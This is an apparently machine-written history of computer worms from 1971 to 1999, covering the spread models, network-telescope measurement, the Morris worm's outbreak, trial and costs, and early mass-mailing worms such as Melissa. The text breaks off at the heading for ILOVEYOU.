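# Computer worms from 1988 to 2009: how they spread, what they disrupted and what they cost

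## What a computer worm is and how its spread is calculated

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Between 1988 and 2009, worms from the Morris worm to Conficker each infected between a few thousand and several million computers. Some also did further damage, such as defacing web pages or deleting files, and the part of a worm that does this is called its payload. Others only spread, but the traffic they generated could still make a network unusable. Flooding of this kind, whether deliberate or accidental, is called denial of service.

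The speed at which a worm spreads determines how long people have to react. For worms that pick their targets at random, a short calculation can estimate that speed fairly well from just the number of vulnerable machines and the rate at which each infected machine tries new addresses.

### Worms and viruses

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a worm as a program that can run independently and can copy a complete working version of itself to other hosts, which are computers connected to a network. In the same glossary, a virus inserts a copy of itself into another program, so it runs only when somebody runs that program. *Worms, Viruses, etc* (Bradner, 1989) makes the same distinction, describing a worm as copying itself without modifying any programs on the systems it reaches.

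*Code-Red* (2002), Moore, Shannon and claffy's study of a 2001 outbreak, uses a different test, under which viruses rely on human intervention and worms do not. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they differ on a self-contained program that arrives as an email attachment and mails itself onward once the recipient opens it. Such a program is a worm only under Shirey's definition. A history of outbreaks needs that broader definition because some of the largest outbreaks depended on a user's click.

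The press called the Morris worm a virus, repeating an early guess by people in computing who had not yet analyzed a copy. A year later, computer scientists were still arguing about the name, according to *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989).

### Creeper and the Xerox worms

The first programs of this kind were experiments that ran with the knowledge of the people whose machines they used. In 1971 Bob Thomas, of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper for the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper started to print a file on one machine, stopped, opened a connection to another machine with the same operating system, moved there with its files and carried on, so that it occupied one machine at a time. Ray Tomlinson wrote a later version that sometimes copied itself instead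 of moving, and a companion program, Reaper, searched the network for copies of Creeper and logged them out.

John Shoch and Jon Hupp built worms at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and took the word from the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. They wanted to use idle computers, and many of the more than 100 machines on the center's network were idle at night. Each worm was a computation split into segments that ran on several machines at once. If one segment disappeared, the others found a free machine and started a replacement. To find one, a segment sent out a query. An idle machine replied that it was free and then loaded the worm through the ordinary start-up procedure, so the worm did not have to break in. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another tested the network's wiring with as many as 120 machines.

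One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed computers. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted, so that it crashed every machine it reached and the surviving segments then searched for another. Some of the machines were behind locked doors, but Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that halted every running worm. It worked, but it left 100 dead machines around the building.

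Shoch and Hupp's article reports that after the test period the worms "ran flawlessly", some for weeks and one for more than a month, and it closes by pointing to further research. Histories often end the story with the overnight crash instead. Moore and colleagues cite the article for their claim that researchers abandoned worms as tools once they saw how dire a malfunction could be, but it doesn't say that. They also date the writing of the programs to 1982, although Shoch and Hupp's *Notes on the "Worm" programs* had already described them in 1980. Why the work at PARC lapsed remains unclear, and the crash may be given as the reason because it makes a good explanation.

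### Addresses, ports, flaws and patches

What the PARC machines gave freely, later worms had to take, and that requires a few facts about networks.

A host that others can reach directly over the internet has a numerical address. In the main system of this period, an address is 32 binary digits long, so there are 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Data travel between addresses in small packets, each carrying a port number that determines which program on the receiving machine gets the data. A web server normally receives data on port 80, so a worm aimed at web servers sends packets to port 80 at one address after another.

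How fast a worm can spread depends partly on which of two sets of rules it uses to send packets. Under TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, the sender transmits a short opening packet and sends its data only after receiving a reply. Under UDP, the User Datagram Protocol, the sender transmits its data without waiting for a reply. Shirey's glossary lists what UDP leaves out, including reliable delivery and flow control. These omissions are drawbacks for most purposes, but they remove a delay for a worm trying addresses blindly, because most addresses never reply and a TCP sender has to wait before giving up on each one. A TCP sender can reduce the delay by keeping many attempts open at once, but each still takes up time and memory. A worm small enough to fit in one UDP packet can go out as fast as the infected machine and its network link allow.

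A worm that arrives this way still has to make the target run it. It usually does so by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider make it do something its owner did not permit. The most common vulnerability in these outbreaks is the buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but does not check the data's length. Data that does not fit overwrites neighbouring memory, including places that control what the program does next, and the machine can end up executing part of the data as instructions. Reynolds describes a 1988 case in which a utility for looking up users received more characters than it had room for.

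A patch is the vendor's fix for such a flaw, and it protects a machine only once somebody installs it. Deleting a worm from an unpatched machine achieves little, because the next scan that reaches the machine can infect it again. The patch gap is the time between the release of a patch and the appearance of a worm that uses the flaw. In principle, owners can install the patch during this time, before the worm appears.

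A firewall filters traffic between a network and the outside, discarding packets according to rules, such as all packets addressed to a given port. It protects the unpatched machines behind it as long as every route into the network passes through it and its rules cover the worm's traffic. These conditions were often not met. For example, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) noted in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that many firewalls let email through untouched.

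### The random-scanning model

Random scanning means trying randomly chosen addresses until a vulnerable host responds. Staniford and colleagues set out the standard model of it, using an equation much older than computer worms. Epidemiologists use the same equation for a disease that passes between people who mix at random.

Let N be the number of vulnerable hosts and a the proportion of them already infected, so that N·a hosts are scanning. Let K be the contact rate, the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host finds per unit of time at the start of the outbreak. In a short interval dt each infected host finds K·dt vulnerable machines. A proportion a of those already has the worm, which leaves K·(1 − a)·dt new infections per scanning host. Multiplying by the number of scanning hosts gives the total of new infections:

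N·da = (N·a) · K·(1 − a) · dt

Dividing both sides by N and by dt leaves

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

To solve it, collect everything containing a on one side: da / [a(1 − a)] = K·dt. The fraction 1/[a(1 − a)] equals 1/a + 1/(1 − a), and integrating gives ln[a/(1 − a)] = K(t − T), where T is a constant. Rearranged, that is the logistic curve:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

At t = T the formula gives a = 1/2, so T is when half the vulnerable hosts have the worm. Well before T, the denominator is close to 1 and the number of infected hosts grows almost exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K.

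It remains to find K. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, derive it from the worm's scanning rate. One random scan hits a vulnerable host with probability N/2^32. A host that makes r scans a second therefore finds

K = r·N / 2^32

vulnerable hosts per second. This clears up something confusing in Staniford and colleagues' discussion, where the speed of an outbreak depends only on K and "not at all on the number of machines". Once K is fixed, that is true. But K itself is proportional to N, so a flaw in widely used software gives a faster worm as well as a bigger one, as the same three authors point out later in their paper.

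Take 100,000 vulnerable hosts and 10 scans a second. About one address in 43,000 belongs to a vulnerable host, so one infected machine needs on average 72 minutes to find its first victim. K is 0.00023 per second, or 0.84 per hour, and the doubling time is about 50 minutes. (Doubling takes less than 72 minutes because each new victim starts scanning at once and adds its own finds.) Now make the scanning 400 times faster, at 4,000 scans a second, roughly the average for Slammer in January 2003, the fastest worm on record in this period. The doubling time drops to about 7 seconds. Starting from a single infected host, the formula gives these times:

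| Share of vulnerable hosts infected | 10 scans a second | 4,000 scans a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 hours | 74 seconds |
| 10% | 11.1 hours | 100 seconds |
| 50% | 13.7 hours | 2 min 4 s |
| 90% | 16.4 hours | 2 min 27 s |
| 99% | 19.2 hours | 2 min 53 s |

The slow worm takes more than half of its 19 hours to reach a tenth of its victims. An administrator watching one network during that time might see very little. The fast worm reaches a tenth of its victims in a minute and a half.

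The curve flattens because fewer vulnerable machines remain uninfected. Infected hosts keep scanning at the same rate, but a growing share of their hits land on machines that already have the worm. The factor (1 − a) in the equation accounts for this. At the halfway point, half the hits are wasted and the outbreak adds victims fastest, at N·K/4, or about 21,000 an hour for the slow worm. After that, the increase in wasted hits outweighs the gain from having more scanners. The last few hosts are hard to find because they are scattered among 4.3 billion addresses. A flattening curve is therefore not evidence that anyone has stopped the worm.

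Staniford and colleagues acknowledged that their model is simplified. They hold N fixed, so nobody patches, unplugs or switches off a machine. Every infected host stays infected and scans at the same speed, whatever its processor or connection. It picks targets uniformly at random from the whole address space, and no firewall blocks it. In practice, repairs make the curve level off lower than the model predicts. The calculation fails for a worm that favours nearby addresses, because its spread depends on how vulnerable machines cluster. The first hour or two are also hard to predict, because 72 minutes is only the average time a single host takes to find a victim, and it may find one much later or almost immediately. Even so, the curve was a reasonable first approximation for Code Red in July 2001, though not for Nimda that September, which spread by several routes at once.

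### Seeing an outbreak from unused addresses

No one can inspect every machine on the internet, so researchers get the data for such a curve from worms' random scans. Most of these scans go to addresses with no vulnerable machine, and many go to addresses with no machine at all. A network telescope is a large block of these unused addresses whose incoming traffic researchers record. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send anything there, so the traffic comes mostly from scanning, misconfiguration or the side effects of attacks elsewhere.

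The best-known telescope belongs to the University of California, San Diego. It covers one in every 256 internet addresses, according to *The UCSD Network Telescope* by CAIDA, the data-analysis group that runs the telescope. It therefore receives about one in 256 of a worm's random probes, and multiplying its count by 256 gives an estimate for the whole internet. If 39 probes arrive each second, infected hosts worldwide are sending about 10,000 per second. If each host sends 10 per second, about 1,000 hosts are infected.

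A telescope's size greatly affects how quickly it detects a host. In a 2004 report on telescopes, Moore and colleagues calculated the detection time for a host that makes 10 random scans a second. A telescope that monitors one in every 256 addresses takes 25.6 seconds on average, and the chance that it has detected the host passes 95 percent after 1.3 minutes. The average rises to 1.8 hours for a telescope 256 times smaller and to more than 13 years for one that monitors a single address.

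The number of probes per second reaching a network telescope follows an outbreak closely even if the telescope is small, but it gives only the product of the number of infected hosts and their scanning rate. For example, 1,000 machines at 10 scans a second produce the same count as 100 machines at 100. Counting the distinct addresses that send probes separates the two, but a host is counted only after one of its probes reaches the telescope. In a simulation with 360,000 vulnerable hosts, the count from a telescope covering one address in 256 matched the true curve, while the count from one 256 times smaller lagged behind it and lost its logistic shape. The number of addresses can also differ from the number of machines. Many providers change a customer's address from time to time, so one infected computer can appear as several, and an office whose machines share one address appears as one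 computer.

TCP also limits what a telescope can record. No machine in the telescope answers, so a TCP worm never gets past its opening packet, and researchers see an attempt to connect to port 80 but can't tell which program made it. Moore, Shannon and claffy counted a host as infected by Code Red only after at least two such packets, to exclude stray traffic. By contrast, a telescope captures all of a UDP worm that fits in one packet. Unused addresses have also become scarcer since Code Red, and in *Through a Smaller Lens*, Degen, Kempen and colleagues repeated a ten-year-old study to find out how much a smaller telescope still shows.

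These methods work only for worms that scan. A worm that mails itself to the names in an address book sends nothing to unused internet addresses, so figures for such outbreaks have to come from mail servers, antivirus companies and victims.

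## The Morris worm of November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By morning it had reached universities, government laboratories and military sites across the United States and made many of their computers too slow to use. It destroyed no files. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly for research, and few of the people who ran them had heard of worms.

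The evidence about the outbreak comes from system logs, mailing lists and people's memories. It is good enough to follow the outbreak almost hour by hour, but not to establish how many machines the worm infected, and the usual figure of 6,000 has little support. No network telescope existed to record the outbreak, and one would have recorded little anyway, because the worm found most of its targets in files on the machines it had already infected.

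### The first night

The two fullest chronologies come from people who fought the worm. Spafford collected reports at Purdue University and gave times in Eastern Standard Time in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). Seeley wrote *A Tour of the Worm* (1989) at the University of Utah and used Pacific time. After conversion, most of their shared entries agree to within minutes, but the earliest are three hours apart. Spafford has the worm running at Cornell at about 5 p.m. Eastern, at MIT at about 6 and at the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30. Seeley puts the MIT and RAND infections at about 6 p.m. and 6:24 Pacific, which is 9 and 9:24 Eastern.

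Probably somebody copied Pacific times into the Eastern list without converting them. The later times fit the rest of the evidence better. The first reports of trouble came in at 9 p.m. Eastern, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation for Congress by the US General Accounting Office. The worm reached a gateway at the University of California, Berkeley, at 10:04, and Princeton, North Carolina and Maryland within the next hour. (All times from here on are Eastern.)

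Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on the gateway soon after the worm arrived. By 11:40 p.m. the Berkeley group had identified two of the ways it spread, through the mail program and remote logins, and had begun to shut off network services.

Seeley recorded the worm's effects on the central computer of Utah's computer science department, where it arrived at 11:49 p.m. The load average, the number of jobs waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. It reached 5 after half an hour and 16 by 1:01 a.m. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 runnable processes, and nobody could use it. (Spafford gives Utah a load average of 100, apparently confusing it with this limit.) Jeff Forys killed the worms at 1:20, but new ones had pushed the load to 27 by 1:41, and he shut the machine down. At 2:21 the load was 37, although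 he was killing worms continuously.

### Four ways in

The worm ran only on Digital Equipment's VAX and Sun Microsystems' Sun-3 computers, and only under Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system or its close relatives. To infect a computer, the worm first sent it a 99-line program, which the target's own software compiled and ran. This program then connected back to the infecting machine and fetched the rest of the worm.

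The worm found new targets by reading the lists of other machines that each host kept for its own use. It started with gateways, the machines that join one network to another, and tried random addresses only inside networks it already knew about. Scanning the whole address space at random would rarely have found a machine, since only about one address in 72,000 belonged to a computer in 1988.

The worm first tried to enter each target through trusted logins. Berkeley Unix let users and administrators list other machines from which a person could log in without a password. This trust was often mutual, so the machines listed on an infected machine were likely to accept logins from it.

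If that failed, the worm tried a buffer overflow in finger, a service that gave out a user's full name, telephone extension and similar details. The service had room for a request of 512 characters, and the worm sent a longer one containing instructions that the machine then ran. This worked only on the VAX. On a Sun, the same request crashed the service.

The mail program, sendmail, came next. Its debugging option let a tester enter commands in place of the recipient's address, and the receiving machine ran them. Vendors and administrators often left the option on because sendmail was hard to configure. Seeley reports that most copies included the option, among them the version Sun shipped.

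Between these attacks the worm guessed passwords. Unix stored them in encrypted form, but in a file that every user could read, so a program could encrypt a guess and look for a match without trying to log in. The worm first tried each user's own names, forwards and backwards, then a built-in list of 432 words, and then the machine's online dictionary. On Seeley's machine, the worm's encryption routine took less than 6 seconds to encrypt 271 passwords, while the standard routine took 54. Some sites told Spafford that the worm had quickly broken over half their passwords. Once it had a user's password, it tried the same one on other machines where that user had an account, and many people had reused their passwords.

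Some of these weaknesses were already known. Seeley cites a 1984 article that reported a survey of more than 100 password files, in which simple variations on the account name revealed between 8 and 30 percent of the passwords. Morris's father, who by 1988 was chief scientist of the government's National Computer Security Center, co-wrote the article. Intruders at Stanford had exploited trusted logins in 1986. No patch could remove either weakness, because both came from people's preference for convenience.

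Berkeley had been warned about the finger flaw before the outbreak. In May 1988, students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, broke into a system through a bug in a different finger program. The system administrator noticed a similar bug in Berkeley's version and wrote to Berkeley, where nobody saw how serious it was. According to Seeley, programmers had accidentally opened the sendmail hole while fixing earlier security bugs. Neither Seeley nor Spafford mentions a patch for sendmail or finger before the outbreak, so even careful administrators apparently had none to install.

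### One copy in seven

*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against conviction, explains how Morris tried to avoid putting several copies of the worm on one machine, which would slow it down and draw attention. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and did not install another if the computer reported that it did. But an administrator could have blocked such a worm by making a clean machine report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response. He underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer.

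Spafford and Seeley worked out the worm's behavior from reconstructions of its source code. A new copy attacked at least one other host before it checked for another copy on its own machine. One in seven new copies, chosen at random, never checked, and nothing in the worm would ever make them quit. The rest contacted any copy already running, and a random draw decided which of the two would quit. The loser first continued guessing passwords, for at least 15 minutes by Seeley's calculation.

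New copies kept reaching infected machines because a copy had no record of the machines its parent had infected, so it attacked its parent's host and those of its siblings. If copies had arrived rarely, the ones that never quit would have mattered little. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in 12 hours against machines that happened to be immune. On a vulnerable machine, 210 successful arrivals would have left about 30 copies that never quit, plus those that had lost to a rival but were still running. Overload made the problem worse, because the check for a rival could fail on a busy machine, and a copy whose check had failed could run indefinitely.

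Morris had also expected ordinary shutdowns, once every week or two, to clear out stray copies, but the machine at Utah became unusable in 77 minutes. The worm carried no payload, and the number of copies alone caused the denial of service.

Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload. Seeley thought the slow exits and the lack of a record of past infections contributed too, and he doubted that the failure was entirely a mistake. The limit on copies slowed the build-up enough for early copies to go unnoticed, and he thought Morris might have accepted a weak limit in exchange for faster spread.

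### Warnings, fixes and closed gateways

At 2:28 on Thursday morning, Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center, who was working with the Berkeley group, posted a warning to a mailing list on internet protocols: "We are currently under attack from an Internet VIRUS." He advised administrators to turn off several services, including mail.

A more useful message followed at 3:34. Morris had seen how fast the worm was multiplying and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who anonymously posted brief instructions for stopping it. To fight the worm, operators had shut down a mail gateway that the message had to pass through, and the message took almost two days to arrive.

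Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a patch for sendmail at 5:54 a.m. His group also suggested renaming the compiler, because the worm needed it to build itself on a new machine. At Purdue, Spafford found his machines so overloaded at 7:30 that he could not read his mail, which included Bostic's message. He read it at 8:18 and forwarded the warning to a newsgroup, a mailing list and more than 30 administrators, most of whom had heard nothing until then. The University of Maryland received his message at 9 that evening.

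At 2:50 p.m., Purdue's staff discovered that the worm had reinfected machines with the sendmail patch installed. Spafford complained that people at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch alone would not protect a machine and had not announced it. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the finger attack at 8:07 that morning, but his message to colleagues went unread for about 12 hours. Two programmers at Purdue worked it out independently in the evening, but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the campus. Bostic posted patches for both flaws later that evening, but they arrived corrupted, and many sites did not have them until Friday.

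Meanwhile, sites were disconnecting from the network. SRI International, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the Arpanet and Milnet, the military's unclassified network, from 11:30 on Thursday morning until 11 on Friday. Administrators who had no patch and did not yet know about the finger flaw had good reason to disconnect. GAO judged that disconnecting was effective in the short run but also delayed news of the fixes. The fixes were distributed mainly over the same network, and almost no sites had arranged another way to receive them.

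Bostic spent much of Thursday on the telephone with panicked administrators. Berkeley posted its patches on Usenet, a system of public newsgroups. Usenet still ran mostly over dial-up modems, so it did not depend on the internet (Metzger, 1998, *Re: 10th anniversary of the Internet Worm*). By coincidence, about 40 leading Unix administrators were in Berkeley that day for a workshop, so they were near the people writing the patches but away from their own machines.

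MIT's team finished reconstructing the worm's source code at 5 on Friday morning and Berkeley's at 9. Bostic posted the final patches at 5:20 that afternoon, and by evening most sites had got rid of the worm. Traffic was close to normal by Tuesday 8 November. Bellcore, the telephone research company where Metzger worked, shut down most of its network on Thursday morning and had most of it running again that evening, but some sites stayed off the internet for more than three weeks because they no longer trusted their systems. Network monitors recorded the last infection attempts in early December.

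Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team, wrote in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the people involved had acted "swiftly and effectively". Spafford called the response ad hoc and wasteful of effort. The two judgments are compatible, because a few dozen volunteers analyzed the worm in about 36 hours, while many administrators learned of it from television or newspapers.

### The figure of 6,000

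Nobody counted the infected machines. GAO found no official estimate and traced the figure of 6,000 to press accounts. These reportedly started from an estimate at MIT that the worm had infected 10 percent of the institute's machines, and someone then applied that percentage to all 60,000 computers on the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris who says he was there when someone came up with the number, remembers it as an even looser guess, not based on any measurement at MIT.

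Even if the MIT estimate was right, one site was a poor basis for estimating the total. The worm could infect only two makes of computer running one family of operating systems, and the share of such machines varied widely from place to place. SRI found the worm on at least a third of the machines it had shut down, while at the University of Pennsylvania none of the machines under attack was vulnerable. Extrapolating from either site would have given a very different total.

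The only estimate based on any kind of survey came from a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet and arrived at 1,000 to 3,000 affected machines. GAO does not name him, but he was Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down an earlier intruder. His method had its own weakness, since it relied on whoever chose to answer. Spafford's first account put the share of machines affected at "less than 5%", which agrees with Stoll's range. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford raised this to between 3,000 and 6,000, citing "some estimates" but no new count. So 6,000 is best read as an upper limit, and the true number may well have been half that or less. GAO's summary opens with "up to 6,000" but the doubts do not appear until page 17, and later writers have mostly repeated the number without the "up to".

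### What the worm cost

The usual estimate of the total cost, between $100,000 and $10 million, also comes from Stoll, as reported by GAO. GAO said the true cost was unknown because the number of infected machines was unknown and the staff time spent on them probably differed from site to site.

The bottom of the range is certainly too low, because GAO reports on the same page that two sites alone lost $172,500, mostly in staff time. NASA's Ames Research Center lost $72,500 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lost $100,000.

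The court cited costs of between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation. An installation was a whole site, which might have had hundreds of computers, so multiplying these figures by the number of infected machines would be a mistake. The prosecution did not need a national total, because the law required only a loss of $1,000 within a year. The figures are useful mainly for showing how uneven the damage was. A site with a few vulnerable machines and a competent administrator lost an afternoon of work, while a large laboratory lost days of work by many people.

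Much higher estimates circulated. *Viruses: Is the Epidemic Here?* (Zalud, 1989), a trade magazine article whose abstract misdates the worm to 1987, put the cost at $96 million for 6,200 computers, or about $15,500 each. More than 900 sites would have had to lose as much as Livermore to reach that total, but the internet had only about 500 networks. Spafford's 2003 reference to "the few thousand dollars in damages" was too low. A total in the low millions seems plausible, but no one has shown it.

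Seeley mentions disruption that these figures barely measure, including email delayed by up to several days, missed deadlines and lost research time. Managers at one institution were so frightened that they wiped every disk that had been online and restored only data they could prove was unaltered.

### United States v. Morris

*The New York Times* named Morris as the worm's author on 5 November. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a felony to intentionally access a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby to cause a loss of $1,000 or more by damaging information or preventing authorized use. It was unclear whether the act covered worms. In June 1989 GAO warned that nobody had used the act against such a program, that it did not define "access", and that merely slowing a computer might not count as preventing its use.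 A jury nevertheless convicted Morris in January 1990.

On appeal, Morris mainly argued that the word "intentionally" required the government to prove he had meant both to get into other people's computers and to stop people from using them. He had meant to get in, but he said he had not meant to stop anyone from using the computers. The government replied that the word applied only to the access.

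The Second Circuit found the law's wording ambiguous and turned to its history. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before the access and again before the damage. When Congress rewrote the provision in 1986, it changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only before the access. The judges concluded that Congress had dropped the requirement of intent for the damage. Some evidence supported Morris, including a House committee report that described the new offense as "malicious damage", but the court treated this as isolated language and gave more weight to the change in wording.

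Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorization, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone on the internet could send mail or use finger. The judges answered that he had not used the mail program or finger for anything like its intended purpose. He had found holes in both that let him into other computers, and his worm had guessed passwords to machines where he had no account.

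Under the 1986 provision, a person who deliberately broke into a computer was legally responsible for the damage that followed, whether or not they intended it. This mattered for worms because an author has very little control over where a worm goes after releasing it. Morris therefore could not use his miscalculated reinfection rule as a defense.

Morris avoided prison. He received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, and had to pay a $10,050 fine and the cost of his supervision. Spafford gives the fine as $10,500, presumably by mistake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Morris completed a doctorate at Harvard in 1999 and became a professor at MIT. The court believed he meant to demonstrate poor security on the network, but Spafford notes that Morris has never discussed the worm in public and regards his motive as unknown.

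### CERT, and two worms on another network

About 50 people met at the National Computer Security Center on 8 November to review the attack. They credited the quick recovery to an informal network of Unix experts and recommended a permanent center to coordinate future responses. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the Arpanet, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It later became the CERT Coordination Center.

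GAO dates the founding of CERT to mid-November. Spafford attributes it to a break-in on 29 November, when an intruder entered a Milnet machine through a flaw in a file-transfer program and the military again cut its links to the Arpanet. Perhaps DARPA had already decided to set up CERT and the break-in sped up the process. CERT began with a coordinating staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. It had no authority to make anyone follow its advice.

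That limit mattered because patches reached machines slowly even when people knew about the danger. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and finger. One large vendor told GAO that a single fix could require about 12 patches for its various machines and cost millions of dollars to distribute. In a series of break-ins that November and December, intruders used a file-transfer flaw that Berkeley had patched in October. Livermore was still waiting for one of its vendors to release its version of the patch. The Mitre Corporation, a defense research contractor, had installed the patch on many computers, but not on the one the intruders entered.

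CERT soon had other worms to deal with. Within a year, two worms appeared that were written for DECnet, a separate set of network rules that Digital Equipment used for its own machines and that the Morris worm could not spread over. The Father Christmas worm of December 1988 got into VAX computers mainly through a default account that administrators had left open, and it mailed users a greeting signed by Father Christmas. In October 1989 a related worm called WANK, for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", spread through NASA's DECnet network in the days before the launch of the Galileo space probe, which carried plutonium for power. Like the Morris worm, it tried obvious passwords, such as the account's own name. WANK was an early political worm. It replaced login screens with an anti-nuclear banner and displayed false messages that it was deleting users' files.

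### Spafford's verdict after fifteen years

In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford concluded that his profession had learned almost nothing from the worm. He sorted the weaknesses of 1988 into misplaced trust between machines, buffer overflows and unsafe default settings, and argued that all three persisted and were in some ways worse. Buffer overflows by then accounted for more than a quarter of newly reported flaws. Vendors had left sendmail's debugging option on to avoid having to help confused customers, and Windows came with network services switched on that most owners did not need for much the same reason.

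He also thought that the internet had become easier to infect. The Morris worm reached at most a tenth of it because the machines ran many different operating systems, and by 2003 that variety had shrunk. Trained people ran most of the computers in 1988, while the typical owner fifteen years later had little or no experience as an administrator. In his view, CERT had become slow, publishing announcements weeks or months after the same news had appeared on mailing lists. He believed that news of fixes was still not reaching many sites, because so many were compromised through flaws that had been patched months earlier.

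Spafford's "almost nothing" is too harsh on his own evidence. He notes that every modern version of Unix had moved encrypted passwords to a file that ordinary users could not read, which blocked the password-guessing attack in the form Morris used. Vendors could make that change once for everybody, but preventing most of the failures Spafford lists required thousands of separate programmers and administrators to work carefully year after year, and they had little commercial reason to do so. He expected to be writing a similar paper in 2013 or 2018.

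## Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sobig: worms sent by email, 1999–2003

Melissa in 1999 and ILOVEYOU in 2000 were mass-mailing worms. Each arrived as an email attachment, ran when the recipient opened it, and then mailed itself to people in the recipient's address book, so neither needed to exploit a buffer overflow or guess a password. The Sobig worms of 2003 worked in much the same way, but were probably written for profit.

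### How a mass-mailing worm spreads

A mass-mailing worm starts with working addresses the victim has compiled, whereas a scanning worm tries addresses without knowing which ones work. The people at those compiled addresses usually know the victim. CERT/CC (2000), the response center set up after the Morris worm, warned in its advisory on ILOVEYOU that recipients would "most likely recognize the sender". Advice to distrust attachments from strangers therefore gave little protection.

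If each infected machine sends m messages and a fraction p of them lead to new infections, each infection causes m·p more, and the outbreak grows as long as m·p is greater than 1. Melissa mailed itself to 50 addresses, so it could grow if more than one message in 50 succeeded. If one in ten succeeds, each victim infects five others. If people take half an hour to open their mail, the sixth round, three hours after the first infection, produces more than 15,000 new infections. Real outbreaks grow more slowly because colleagues appear in each other's address books, so many messages reach people who already have the worm.

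A scanning worm can infect an unattended machine at any hour, but an emailed worm sits in the mailbox until somebody comes to work and opens it. Its spread therefore follows office hours in each time zone.

The overlap between address books also explains why mail servers failed. In an organization where 1,000 people have each other's addresses, a worm that mails the whole address book sends about 100,000 messages if just 100 of them open the attachment. That can bring down the mail system even though 90% of people never opened it.

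Patching did little against these worms because they mostly used software as its makers intended. Melissa was written in the macro language of Microsoft Word, and CERT/CC (1999) knew of no new vulnerability that it exploited. ILOVEYOU ran on a Windows feature for executing scripts. Users could turn that feature off, but CERT/CC cautioned that they might lose functions they wanted. Until mail filtering improved, the main defenses were antivirus updates and the user's own suspicion. (Nimda, in 2001, combined email with other routes and did exploit flaws.)

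### Melissa, March 1999

A macro is a small program stored in a document to automate a repeated task. Macro viruses had existed since 1995, and by 1998 there were more than 1,000 variants. They spread mostly when people exchanged infected files, whereas Melissa emailed the files automatically.

GAO's *Information Security* (1999), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes what happened when a user opened an infected document. Melissa disabled some of Word's features, which made it harder to notice, and emailed the document to the first 50 entries in each address book in Outlook, a mail program. If an entry was a mailing list, everyone on the list received a copy. Melissa also altered Word so that documents the user later opened and closed became infected, and it could then mail out confidential ones. Melissa was a virus under both of the definitions discussed earlier, because it inserted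 itself into documents and needed a person to open them, but it belongs in a history of worms because it spread by mailing those documents to other people.

The first confirmed reports of Melissa came in on Friday 26 March 1999. By Monday, according to GAO, it had reached more than 100,000 computers at more than 300 organizations. GAO took these figures from CERT/CC, whose FAQ also gives the 100,000 (CERT/CC, 1999). Two months later, in written answers to Congress, GAO (1999) still gave the same figures. It had no separate count for federal agencies because the government had no system for collecting reports of such incidents. The figures presumably leave out organizations that did not report infections, so the true total was probably higher.

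One site received 32,000 copies of Melissa in 45 minutes. At 50 messages per victim, 640 opened documents could have produced that many, or fewer if the address books contained mailing lists. Some sites took their mail systems offline. GAO knew of no permanent damage and cited press reports that organizations that had trained and warned their staff fared much better than others.

Melissa was also hard to eliminate. In November 2003 Richard Pethia, the director of CERT/CC, testified that reports of new outbreaks were still arriving. In his statement, printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Computer Viruses* (2003), he gave this as an example of slow patching. That explanation is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's own finding that Melissa used no new flaw. The outbreaks seem more likely to have come from people reopening old infected documents.

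Suspicion first fell on a virus writer known as VicodinES, who was supposedly distributing Melissa from an America Online account called Sky Roket. After a tip from America Online, investigators concluded that another man, David Smith, had stolen the account, and they arrested him. GAO thought they might never have identified Smith without the company's help. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and admitted to causing more than $80 million in damage. Like Morris, he said he had not intended the damage.

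### ILOVEYOU, May 2000

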